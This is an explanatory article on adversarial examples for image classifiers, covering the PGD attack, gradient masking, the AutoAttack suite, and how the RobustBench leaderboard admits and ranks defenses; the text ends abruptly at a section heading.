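# Robust-accuracy leaderboards and what they counted as progress in adversarial defenses

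## Adversarial examples and the problem of judging a defense

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In the best-known cases, an attacker adjusts the pixels of a photograph by amounts too small for a person to notice, and a neural network that labeled the original correctly gives the adjusted version a different label. Researchers have proposed many methods, called defenses, for making models resist such changes. From 2020 on, public leaderboards, most notably RobustBench, ranked defenses by a single number, the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under a fixed, strong attack. Judging what that number is worth requires knowing how the attacks work and why researchers had so often misjudged defenses before the leaderboards existed.

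### Images and small changes

An image classifier is a function that takes the numbers in an image and returns one score for each class on a fixed list ("dog", "truck" and so on). The class with the highest score is the classifier's answer. A color image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers divide by 255 so that the values run from 0 to 1.

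Most of the research discussed here uses three collections of labeled images. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes of common objects, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. CIFAR-100 has the same number of images in 100 finer classes, with 600 images per class. The version of ImageNet used in this research has larger photographs in 1,000 classes, and attacks on it take far more computation. All three are still in use, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reports results on each through RobustBench.

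Attacks on simple spam filters go back to 2004 or earlier. For deep image networks, the starting point is *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which showed that a hardly perceptible change to an image could fool a network. Szegedy and colleagues found such changes by searching for the one that most increased the network's prediction error. The same change could also fool a second network trained on different images.

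In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed an explanation for why such small changes matter. Suppose a model computes a score by multiplying each of 3,072 inputs by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01 and adding up the results. An attacker raises each input with a positive weight by 8/255 and lowers each input with a negative weight by the same amount. Every change then raises the score, by a total of 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96. If the attacker had picked the directions at random, most of the changes would have cancelled out, and the score would typically have changed by about 0.017. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that they behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen. In one demonstration, they changed how GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, classified an image by altering each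 value by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record.

### Norms, budgets and threat models

A norm measures the size of a change. The l-infinity norm is the largest amount by which any single value moves. The l2 norm is the straight-line distance, or the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value. A norm budget, written ε (epsilon), is the largest norm the attacker may use.

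On CIFAR-10 the usual l-infinity budget is 8/255, or about 0.031. A red value of 120 can then become anything from 112 to 128, and the image's other 3,071 values can all change by as much at the same time. An l2 budget limits the combined size of all the changes. With a budget of 0.5, the attacker could move one value by half its range or all 3,072 values by about 2.3/255 each. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, adopted both of these budgets for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and an l-infinity budget of 4/255 for ImageNet. They took the figures from earlier researchers, who had meant them to be small enough that no allowed change alters the true label.

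The budget is one part of the threat model, the statement of what an attacker knows and which changes to the input are allowed. Real attackers don't have to keep their changes within a norm bound. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, called the norm-bounded threat model "highly limited" but defended it because it is precise and because a model that fails under this threat model will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, still described this simplified problem as largely unsolved.

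The threat model also specifies what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights and how the defense works, and can therefore compute its gradients (the directions in which small changes to the input alter the output most). A black-box attacker can only send inputs and observe the outputs, but can still be effective. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) sent images of handwritten digits to classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google and used the returned labels to train a substitute model. They then built adversarial examples against the substitute and sent them to the original classifiers, a method called a transfer attack. After 800 queries, the Amazon model misclassified 96.19% of these examples and the Google model 88.94%, though the permitted change was large, at 0.3 per pixel on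 a scale from 0 to 1.

Defenses nonetheless face their main test against the white-box attacker. Cryptographers have long followed Kerckhoffs' principle that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows its design. Carlini and colleagues applied this principle to adversarial defenses, arguing that a defender may keep a replaceable secret such as a key but should not count on hiding the method. Another reason is that a model that withstands an attacker with full knowledge also withstands one with less, while the reverse does not hold. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), accepts that white-box attacks rest on very strong assumptions and says the main reason to study them is to test the worst case.

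### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

The standard white-box attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Training a network means adjusting its weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong the answers are. PGD keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image to increase the loss. Goodfellow and his co-authors had already proposed a version with a single step, the fast gradient sign method, which moves every value by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the case for many smaller steps:

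$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^{t} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

Here x is the original image, y is its correct label, θ is the network's weights, L is the loss, α is the step size, and S is the set of allowed changes. Π is projection, which moves a point that has left the allowed region back to the nearest point inside it.

1. Start at a random point within the budget around the original image.
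2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every value by α in the direction that increases the loss.
4. Pull back any value that has gone beyond the budget or outside the range from 0 to 1.
5. Repeat from step 2 a fixed number of times, then check whether the model's answer is wrong.

The red value in the earlier example was 120. With a budget of 8 and steps of 2 (all in units of 1/255), a random start might put it at 123. If the gradient then points upward three times in a row, the value goes to 125, 127 and 129, and the projection pulls it back to 128. For an l2 budget, the step follows the gradient itself instead of its sign, and the projection shortens the whole change when its length exceeds the budget.

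PGD finds a local maximum of the loss, but a higher one may exist elsewhere within the budget. Mądry and colleagues tested this by restarting the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The maxima they found were far apart but had almost the same loss. They conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. This was reasonable for the networks they examined, but it does not carry over to networks whose gradients are useless.

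The same paper put attack and defense into one formula:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding, for a given image, the allowed change δ that makes the loss as large as possible. The outer minimum is the defender's problem of finding weights that keep this worst-case loss low on average over the data. Adversarial training alternates between solving the two approximately. For each batch of training images, it runs PGD against the current network, then updates the weights using the altered images and their correct labels. Mądry's group used seven steps of size 2 for a budget of 8 on CIFAR-10. The method has changed little since. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used ten steps of the same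 size and estimated that a ten-step attack makes each training iteration take nine times as much compute as an ordinary one.

Training on random noise is no substitute for training on adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues found that an undefended network misclassified 89.4% of adversarial images of handwritten digits, and networks trained on randomly perturbed digits did about as badly (86.2% and 90.4%). Adversarial training reduced the error rate to 17.9%, but this was measured with a one-step attack, and a stronger attack might have raised it considerably.

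### Why a failed attack proves little

The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry's group trained shows how much the choice of attack matters. Every row below is for that network, and every attack has a budget of 8/255.

| Attack | Accuracy of the network |
|---|---|
| None (unaltered images) | 87.3% |
| PGD, 7 steps, transferred from an ordinarily trained copy | 86.0% |
| PGD, 7 steps, transferred from an adversarially trained copy | 64.2% |
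| Fast gradient sign method, white-box | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps, white-box | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps, white-box | 45.8% |

Someone who tried only the transfer attack in the second row would have concluded that the network was almost immune, and someone who stopped at the one-step attack would have reported 56% accuracy. The network's robust accuracy, which is its accuracy under the worst allowed changes, is at most 45.8%, and the table doesn't show how much lower it is.

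Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) stated in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that one working attack, which anyone can check, is enough to show that a defense fails, while showing that it holds requires showing that no attack can succeed. When an attack fails, an evaluator cannot tell from the failure alone whether there was no adversarial example to find or the attack missed it. Testing every possible image is infeasible. With a budget of 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 levels, so the number of candidate images can have more than 3,700 digits. Some defenses come with a mathematical proof of robustness, but when the leaderboards began, these could guarantee much less on CIFAR-10 than adversarially trained networks seemed to achieve.

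A defense causes gradient masking when it leaves gradient-based attacks without useful gradients although adversarial examples still exist. Attacks then fail for a reason unrelated to robustness. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, constructed a very simple case to defeat CLEVER, a method of estimating robustness from gradients. His example rounds every input value up to the next multiple of 1/255 before it enters an otherwise undefended network. Values in ordinary 8-bit images are already such multiples, so the network's answers on those images don't change. But 0.4701 and 0.4702 now both become 120/255. Such a tiny change doesn't affect the output, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. PGD uses the sign of the gradient, which is then also zero, so every step leaves the image at its random starting point and the attack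 will usually fail.

The network is exactly as fragile as before, since any adversarial image whose pixel values are multiples of 1/255 passes through the rounding unchanged. An attacker who knows about the rounding can leave it out when computing gradients, a trick that Athalye and colleagues developed into a general technique. The attacker can also build the attack on the unrounded network and transfer it.

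A defense's author can obfuscate gradients unintentionally. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) describes the same effect in networks compressed by rounding their internal numbers. Athalye's group listed several warning signs: a one-step attack does better than one with many steps, a black-box attack does better than a white-box attack, or a much larger budget does not make the attack more successful. Researchers came to treat the list as a test that a defense could pass. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) objected that the signs do not cover every case, so their absence does not prove that a defense is free of gradient obfuscation.

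Before 2020, researchers normally tested their own defenses and chose the attacks, step sizes and numbers of steps themselves, which made results from different papers hard to compare. A reported 50% and a reported 46% might describe the same network under seven steps of PGD and under twenty. Carlini's group responded in 2019 with a long list of recommendations for careful testing, but Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that even papers that tried to follow the recommendations could overestimate their defenses. They thought the field lacked a procedure that worked without fresh tuning for every new defense, and that it was very hard to tell good ideas from bad ones without an independent test. They proposed AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, as a minimal test for every defense. Croce and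 colleagues built RobustBench around it later that year. By then the literature on adversarial examples had passed 3,000 papers, and it was often unclear which of the defenses in them worked.

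## Robust accuracy and how AutoAttack estimates it

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly whatever allowed change an attacker makes. Take n test images x₁ to xₙ with correct labels y₁ to yₙ, and write f_c(x) for the score that the classifier gives to class c. Then

$$\mathrm{RA}(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{\delta\in S}\;\mathbf{1}\left[\arg\max_{c} f_c(x_i+\delta)=y_i\right]$$

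The bracket equals 1 if the classifier is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the minimum is taken over the set S of allowed changes. An image therefore counts as 0 if any allowed change makes the classifier wrong. S includes leaving the image unchanged, so an image the classifier already gets wrong also counts as 0, and robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy.

### Bounds from above and below

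Croce and colleagues point out that computing that minimum exactly is NP-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer. This means that no known method has a running time that stays manageable in every case as the network grows. The difficulty comes from the hidden units, which typically pass their input on if it is positive and output 0 otherwise. With each unit fixed as on or off, the network is linear and the worst change is easy to find, but changes within the budget can switch units on or off. If 100 units could be either on or off, there are up to 2^100 combinations, or about 10^30. Exact methods have to rule these combinations out, and they cannot do so for networks as large as those on leaderboards.

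If PGD finds an allowed change that fools the classifier, the image contributes 0 to robust accuracy, and further search can't change that. If PGD finds no such change, the evaluator counts the image as robust, even though one may exist. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy.

A certificate errs in the other direction. It is a mathematical proof that no allowed change alters the classifier's answer on a particular image. One simple method replaces each pixel value with the interval it can occupy (112 to 128 for a red value of 120 under the usual budget) and works out, layer by layer, the range that every number in the network can then take. If the lowest possible score for the correct class is still above the highest possible score for every other class, the proof succeeds. The ranges come out too wide, because the method lets every number take its worst value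 at once, even where no single image could produce that combination. Many images that really are robust fail the test for this reason, so the share of images with a proof is a lower bound:

$$\text{certified accuracy}\;\le\;\text{robust accuracy}\;\le\;\text{accuracy under attack}\;\le\;\text{clean accuracy}$$

The two bounds can come close together. Croce and Hein attacked a network trained for certification on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The proof covered 93.32% of the test images at a budget of 0.3, and AutoAttack left 93.96% correctly classified, so the network's robust accuracy lies within that 0.64-point interval. Such a small gap is unusual. In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) describe a significant gap between what attacks and certificates establish, and say that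 most certification methods either failed to scale to large datasets or needed much more computation.

RobustBench ranks by the upper bound because, according to Croce and colleagues, certificates often greatly underestimate robustness, especially for networks that weren't trained with certification in mind, while attacks usually come much closer to the true figure. Ranking by the lower bound would have put most adversarially trained networks near the bottom, and the order would have reflected how easy each network is to certify.

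This choice puts certified defenses at a disadvantage, as shown by the 2024 CIFAR-10 table that Carlini reproduced in *Initial Query* as a test question for a language model. A small, verifiably robust network ranked 88th of 95 entries. AutoAttack estimated its robust accuracy at 32.64%, and its proof guaranteed 32.24%, but the table gave the guaranteed figure only in a note under the paper's title. The network ranked 87th was listed at 34.22%, which is only an upper bound. The table gives no lower bound to show that this network's robust accuracy exceeds 32.24%. Proving a score therefore does not improve a defense's rank. However, the certified network's clean accuracy was only 44.73%, compared with 91.51% for the network ranked above it, and few users would accept accuracy that low under any ranking rule.

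With the upper bound as the yardstick, everything depends on how good the attack is.

### Auto-PGD and the step size

AutoAttack runs four attacks, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes it as RobustBench's standard tool. The first two attacks are versions of Auto-PGD, which Croce and Hein designed so that the evaluator doesn't have to choose a step size. Ordinary PGD uses a fixed step size, which can be so large that the attack keeps jumping over the best points or so small that it never gets far from the start. Croce and Hein found that for most step sizes the loss levelled off after a few iterations, so an attack run for 1,000 iterations was not necessarily stronger than one run for 100.

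Auto-PGD begins with a step of twice the budget. With a budget of 8/255, one such step can carry a pixel value from one end of its allowed range to the other. Each update combines three quarters of the new gradient step with one quarter of the previous movement, which keeps the early, very large steps from swinging about too much. In a run of 100 iterations, the algorithm checks its progress at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size in either of two cases:

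- fewer than 75% of the updates since the last check raised the loss;
- the step size stayed the same at the last check, and the best loss found so far has not improved since.

After each halving, the search resumes from the best point found so far. If the step were halved at every check, it would fall from 16/255 to 1/255 by iteration 70. The search explores the whole allowed region during the long first stretch, then refines the best point during the shorter ones.

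Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six fixed-step versions of PGD (with and without momentum, at three step sizes) on 43 defended networks. When all of them maximized the usual cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD did better than the best of the six on 32 networks. Most of the exceptions were networks on which PGD worked best with the largest step, twice the perturbation budget. PGD with such large steps is a loosely guided random search, so its success suggests that the gradients were of little use.

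### The loss and how rescaling defeats it

The second choice an evaluator makes is which loss to maximize. Most have used cross-entropy, the loss that classifiers normally minimize in training. Researchers call the raw class scores logits and write them as z. Cross-entropy first turns the logits into probabilities and then takes the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability:

$$p_c=\frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}},\qquad \mathrm{CE}=-\log p_y,\qquad \nabla_x \mathrm{CE}=(p_y-1)\,\nabla_x z_y+\sum_{i\neq y}p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

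Suppose a network with three classes gives the correct class a logit of 2 and the others 0.5 and 0. The probabilities are then about 0.74, 0.16 and 0.10, and the gradient is informative. Multiplying all the network's logits by 100 doesn't change its answers or its robust accuracy, because the largest logit stays the largest on every image. But the second class's probability falls below 10^-65. Computers usually run these networks in single precision, which cannot represent a positive number that small, so they store that probability as 0 and the correct class's probability as exactly 1. Every term of the gradient is then 0, and PGD gets stuck at its starting point, as it did with the rounded inputs.

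A network can end up with very large logits even when nobody intended to mask its gradients. Croce and Hein examined a published CIFAR-10 network whose cross-entropy gradient was zero in almost every entry. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy reduced its accuracy only from 81.30% on clean inputs to 79.67%. Dividing the logits by a constant before attacking made PGD far more effective. But the right constant differs between networks, so an evaluator still has to tune the attack for each one.

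Croce and Hein's solution was a loss that ignores the scale. They called it the difference of logits ratio, or DLR:

$$\mathrm{DLR}=\frac{\max_{c\neq y}z_c-z_y}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

Here z₍₁₎ is the highest logit and z₍₃₎ the third highest. The numerator is the highest logit among the wrong classes minus the correct class's logit, and the denominator measures the spread of the top logits. In the example, the loss is (0.5 − 2)/(2 − 0) = −0.75. Multiplying the logits by 100 gives −150/200, which is also −0.75. Adding a constant to every logit also leaves the loss unchanged. The loss lies between −1 and 0 for a correctly classified image and is positive only when a wrong class has a higher logit than the correct one. An older loss by Carlini and Wagner uses the numerator alone, so its size depends on the scale of the logits.

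The version that matters most in practice aims at one particular wrong class t:

$$\text{Targeted DLR}=\frac{z_t-z_y}{z_{(1)}-\tfrac12\left(z_{(3)}+z_{(4)}\right)}$$

The denominator had to change because the target may be the third-ranked class. With the old denominator, the numerator and denominator would then differ only in sign, so the loss would be −1 everywhere nearby and its gradient would be zero. The new denominator uses the fourth-highest logit, so this attack works only on classifiers with at least four classes (Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues, 2022, *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*). On the network with the vanishing gradient, Auto-PGD with the targeted loss lowered accuracy from 79.67% to 41.16%.

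The table gives the average accuracy that Croce and Hein measured over the same 43 networks. The PGD column uses the fixed-step setting that most often did best, and the DLR row uses the untargeted loss. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

| Loss | Fixed-step PGD | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% |

Replacing the loss lowered average robust accuracy by 4 to 5 points, while the automatic step size lowered it by 1 or 2. The automatic step size still matters for a shared test because the best fixed step varied between networks, and evaluators would otherwise have had to search for it.

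### FAB and the Square Attack

The third attack, FAB (fast adaptive boundary), looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer, whereas PGD looks for the highest loss within the budget. The evaluator then checks whether FAB's change fits the budget. At each iteration, FAB treats the difference between two classes' logits as a linear function of the image and computes the nearest point at which the two would be equal. It moves toward that point while also steering back toward the original image, and keeps the smallest successful change it has found. FAB takes gradients of the logits without converting them to probabilities, so very large logits do not reduce its gradients to zero.

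The original version of FAB compares the correct class with every other class at each iteration. This requires one gradient per class, which is practical for the ten classes of CIFAR-10 but takes too much computation for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. The targeted version, FAB-T, uses only the boundary between the correct class and one other chosen class, so the amount of computation no longer grows with the number of classes.

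The Square Attack uses no gradients. It picks a square at a random position in the image, shifts the colors inside it up or down as far as the budget allows, and queries the network for its scores. It keeps the change if it brings the network closer to a mistake and discards it otherwise, then tries another square. The first squares cover most of the image, and later ones are smaller.

On ordinary adversarially trained networks, this random search is clearly weaker than Auto-PGD, but it is useful on networks whose gradients are misleading. One defense, k-winners-take-all, keeps only the strongest signals in each layer, which makes the network's output jump abruptly as the image changes. On one such network, FAB-T found no adversarial examples, so accuracy stayed at its clean value of 79.28%. Auto-PGD with the targeted loss lowered accuracy to 32.34%, and the Square Attack lowered it to 20.44%.

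For each of the four attacks, Croce and Hein found the network on which it fell furthest short of the best of the four. The shortfall was 89 points for Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, 70 for the Square Attack, 59 for FAB-T and just under 12 for Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss. Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss would be the obvious choice for an evaluator who could run only one attack.

### What the standard version runs

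Descriptions of AutoAttack differ in detail, partly because Croce and Hein revised it in August 2020, when they replaced the untargeted DLR and FAB attacks with targeted ones. Croce and Hein (2020), in *AutoAttack*, the documentation of their code, list these attacks for the standard version:

1. Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss, untargeted, with one start (APGD-CE).
2. Auto-PGD on the targeted DLR loss, once for each of nine target classes (APGD-T).
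3. FAB-T, also once for each of nine target classes.
4. The Square Attack, with up to 5,000 queries per image.

Each run of the first three attacks has 100 iterations. The nine targets are the wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image. They cover every wrong class on CIFAR-10, but leave out 90 on CIFAR-100 and 990 on ImageNet. Using targets made the test stronger. Targeted Auto-PGD gave a lower accuracy than the untargeted form on 35 of 36 networks across the three datasets, by as much as 12.48 points. The code also includes a version that takes more computation, adding untargeted attacks with five restarts each, and another for defenses that use randomness.

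The attacks run in sequence, starting with APGD-CE on the images that the network classifies correctly. Once an attack finds an adversarial example for an image, that image counts as broken and later attacks skip it. The score is the share of test images that remain unbroken after the last attack, the Square Attack. Running all four attacks on every image and counting an image as broken if any of them succeeds would give the same score but take much more computation. Different attacks often succeed on different images, so the combined score can be lower than any single attack's. For one network in Croce and Hein's test, the best single attack left 29.10% of the images unbroken, and the four together left 26.93%.

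The name "parameter-free" is slightly misleading, because the 75% threshold, the first step of twice the budget, the 100 iterations and the nine targets are all parameters. Croce and Hein fixed them once and used the same values for every network, dataset and norm, so the person running the test has nothing to set. The result therefore doesn't depend on that person's skill or interest in a good result. However, designers of defenses also know the test in advance, and a later section explains how an attack built for one particular defense can do better than this fixed set.

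### An example with 1,000 images

In *Less is more?*, Melis, Scionis and colleagues (2025) recorded what each stage contributes on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The table shows the results after each stage for two of their networks, at an l-infinity budget of 8/255. The first is a WideResNet-28-10, a common type of image network, trained adversarially with generated images, and the second is a k-winners-take-all network. Times are cumulative and were measured on one graphics processor.

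| After | WideResNet: images left | Score | Time | k-winners-take-all: images left | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | 714 | 71.4% | 1 min | 344 | 34.4% |
| APGD-T | 678 | 67.8% | 9 min | 233 | 23.3% |
| FAB-T | 678 | 67.8% | 21 min | 233 | 23.3% |
| Square Attack | 678 | 67.8% | 41 min | 137 | 13.7% |

The WideResNet's clean accuracy on the full test set is 92.44%, so it probably classified about 924 of these images correctly before any attack. APGD-CE made it misclassify roughly 210 of them. APGD-T then ran on the remaining 714 and succeeded on 36. FAB-T and the Square Attack ran on the last 678 and succeeded on none. The final score of 67.8% is close to the 67.31% that RobustBench lists for this network on all 10,000 images.

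If one of the 678 surviving images has an adversarial example within the budget that all four attacks missed, the correct count is 677 and the score is 0.1 points too high. On the full CIFAR-10 test set, a single miss adds 0.01 points, and on the 5,000 images that RobustBench uses for ImageNet, it adds 0.02. Misses accumulate because an attack cannot push the score below the network's true robust accuracy on the images tested. Stopping after APGD-CE would have missed 36 adversarial examples and given a score of 71.4%. On the k-winners-take-all network, leaving out the Square Attack would have added 96 images to the count, or 9.6 points to the score.

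For the WideResNet, the last two attacks took more than three quarters of the running time and did not change the result. Melis and colleagues found almost the same on two other networks without masked gradients, and recommended running only the two Auto-PGD attacks unless there is reason to suspect masking. This is sensible advice for a researcher checking a familiar kind of network, but the people running a public leaderboard accept networks from strangers and have to find out which ones mask their gradients.

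### Random seeds, running costs and gaps between ranks

AutoAttack chooses starting points and squares at random, so two runs on the same network can give different results. Croce and colleagues repeated the evaluation with four random seeds on four networks.

| Dataset and norm | Network | Robust accuracy (mean ± standard deviation) | Time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity | WideResNet-28-10 | 62.82% ± 0.016 | 11.8 hours |
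| CIFAR-10, l2 | WideResNet-28-10 | 78.80% ± 0.000 | 15.1 hours |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity | WideResNet-34-10 | 28.84% ± 0.018 | 6.6 hours |
| ImageNet, l-infinity | ResNet-18 | 25.31% ± 0.010 | 1.6 hours |

The largest standard deviation, 0.018 points, corresponds to about two images in 10,000. Software versions made more difference than the seeds. Using different versions of the programming libraries changed the same network's clean accuracy on ImageNet by up to 0.16 points, so Croce and colleagues fixed the versions.

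AutoAttack takes longer to test robust networks because more of their images withstand the early attacks and go on to the later ones. The WideResNet in the worked example needed an average of 6,683 forward and backward passes per image, while measuring clean accuracy takes a single forward pass. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) compared AutoAttack with another attack, BETA, on the top RobustBench models and found that BETA was 5.11 times faster on average and that AutoAttack's estimates were no better. Some researchers run a reduced version of AutoAttack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* left out FAB and shortened the other attacks, and its scores were about 0.5 points above the leaderboard's.

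Half a point is a large difference on this leaderboard. The RobustBench documentation by Croce and colleagues lists 75 defended networks for CIFAR-10 under the l-infinity norm, scoring from 41.44% to 73.71%. The median gap between one network and the next is 0.25 points, or 25 test images. Among the top ten it is 0.61 points, while in the middle of the table 21 networks lie between 56.14% and 58.50%. A trimmed test could therefore lift a network past several others. The seeds have a much smaller effect, less than a tenth of the median gap, and could plausibly reverse the order only where networks are nearly tied. Of the 74 gaps, 11 are 0.03 points or smaller, including three exact ties.

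Sampling of the test images adds more uncertainty than the seeds do. If the 10,000 images are a sample from a larger population of similar images, a score of 67% has a standard error of about 0.47 points. The uncertainty about the difference between two networks is usually smaller, because both are tested on the same images and tend to fail on many of the same ones, but it can still be a quarter of a point or more.

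Croce and colleagues' seed test also held the trained network fixed and repeated only the attack. Retraining the network from a different random start would produce a different network with a somewhat different score, and the leaderboard normally shows just one. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026), which compares faster forms of adversarial training, instead reports the mean and standard deviation over three runs with different seeds. Without such repeats, a lead of a quarter of a point is good evidence that one particular network withstands AutoAttack on slightly more of these 10,000 images than another, but weak evidence that its training method is better.

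## What RobustBench admits, tests and ranks

AutoAttack can give any network a score, but a public ranking also needs rules for which networks may enter, how large the perturbation budget is, and what happens when someone finds a better attack. Croce and colleagues set these rules after looking at what had gone wrong in earlier attempts to compare defenses.

### Earlier comparisons

Mądry's group had put its MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks online as public challenges and kept a table ranking the attacks that did best against each one. Researchers tried so many new attacks on these networks, and on a similar pair by Zhang and colleagues, that Croce and colleagues suspected some attacks had become specialized to them. By 2021 the best attack on the Mądry group's CIFAR-10 network led the next one by 0.03 percentage points, or three test images.

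Competitions at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2017 and 2018 ranked defenses, but they had deadlines and could only capture the best defenses at the time. The website robust-ml.org had no deadline and collected researchers' claims about their defenses, together with other people's attempts to break them. Its organizers ran no standard attack, so a defense that nobody had attacked could be listed beside one that had survived several attempts. According to Croce and colleagues, outsiders contributed too few evaluations to keep the site up to date.

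DEEPSEC, a 2019 benchmark by Ling and colleagues, ran many attacks against many defenses. In a critique published the same year, Nicholas Carlini objected that DEEPSEC averaged its results over attacks. If four weak attacks leave a network at 80% accuracy and a fifth brings it down to 0%, the average is 64%, but a real attacker would use the fifth. Carlini also objected that DEEPSEC tested defenses under threat models they had not been trained for, and that some of its perturbations were far too large.

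Chen and Gu built a table around RayS, their black-box attack, which uses only the labels a network returns, not its scores. RayS was among the best attacks of that kind, but working from labels alone severely weakens an attack, and the accuracies in the table tended to be higher than those the defenses' own papers had reported. The direct predecessor of RobustBench was a table that Croce and Hein kept for AutoAttack. Croce and colleagues now maintain only RobustBench.

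### Which defenses may not enter

A fixed attack can only rank defenses on which it works reasonably well. Croce and colleagues therefore admit a network only if it has non-zero gradients, involves no randomness and runs no optimization loop when it classifies an image.

The rule about gradients excludes defenses that reduce their inputs to a few levels, by rounding or other means. Thermometer encoding, for example, which Buckman and colleagues proposed in 2018, replaces each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones showing which of a series of thresholds the value has passed. A small change usually crosses no threshold, so the gradient is zero, as with rounded inputs. Of AutoAttack's four attacks, only the Square Attack would still be useful, and Croce and colleagues regard gradient-free attacks as weaker. An attacker can approximate the encoding when computing gradients, but somebody has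 to choose the approximation for each defense, which is hard to build into a standard test. Croce and colleagues also knew of no competitive defense that relied solely on zero gradients.

The ban on randomness excludes ME-Net, a 2019 defense by Yang and colleagues that deletes random pixels, reconstructs the image from the rest and classifies the reconstruction. A gradient computed on one run may not help much on the next, when different pixels are missing. Attackers usually respond by averaging gradients over many runs, but Tramèr and colleagues showed in 2020 that this is not always enough. The formula for robust accuracy also doesn't fit randomized defenses, because it gives each image either a 1 or a 0, while a network might classify the same altered image correctly on seven runs out of ten.

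This rule has a drawback, because randomness can also provide provable robustness. In randomized smoothing, which Cohen and colleagues developed in 2019, a classifier labels many noisy copies of an image, and the size of the majority for one label yields a guarantee. RobustBench says in its statement of aims that defenses breaking its rules often just make gradient-based attacks harder, but it names smoothing as an exception. Networks with provable robustness may enter, but the example in the documentation is deterministic, and Cohen's method appears in neither of the CIFAR-10 tables.

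Defense-GAN, published by Samangouei and colleagues in 2018, breaks the rule against optimization loops. Given an image, it searches for the most similar image that a generative model can produce, then classifies that image instead. If the search takes 200 steps, an attacker has to work backward through all 200 to compute one gradient, and a single Auto-PGD run of 100 iterations would involve 20,000 search steps per image. Croce and colleagues say that such defenses usually need attacks with hand-designed losses. They mention that a standard test for defenses that adapt at test time could be added later.

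Croce and colleagues acknowledged that these rules could discourage research on the excluded methods. They put reliability ahead of openness because the table might otherwise fill up with defenses whose robustness was drastically overestimated. They promised to lift each restriction once there was a reliable standard test for the defenses it excluded, but all three are still in the project's documentation. The rules also do not exclude every network with misleading gradients. The k-winners-take-all network, on which the Square Attack did better than the gradient-based attacks, satisfies all three and ranks 94th.

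### Submitting a network

Anyone can propose a network by filling in a template on the project's GitHub page. Besides meeting the restrictions, a new entry needs a public paper or preprint describing the method, and the trained weights, which submitters can send privately if they don't want to publish them. The maintainers then run AutoAttack themselves. They may also list a network temporarily based on the submitters' own AutoAttack run, but they mark it as unverified and can remove it if the weights never arrive.

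The project's software fills in the clean accuracy and the accuracy under AutoAttack. Submitters enter the rest by hand, including the architecture, whether they used additional data, and the robust accuracy their paper reported. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, a 2020 paper that the documentation uses as its example, reported a robust accuracy of 58%, while its model's accuracy under AutoAttack is 53.42%.

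A second template is for people whose attack reduced a listed network's accuracy further than AutoAttack did. Croce and colleagues also said they would replace AutoAttack if another standardized attack consistently beat it on many networks with a similar amount of computation.

Every network in a table faces the same budget, with small exceptions. Seven entries in the main CIFAR-10 table carry a note that they use 0.031, or about 7.9/255, instead of 8/255. ImageNet networks crop and resize photographs differently, which Croce and colleagues treat as a design choice. They can still apply 4/255 at every resolution because the l-infinity norm limits each value separately.

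### The columns and the order

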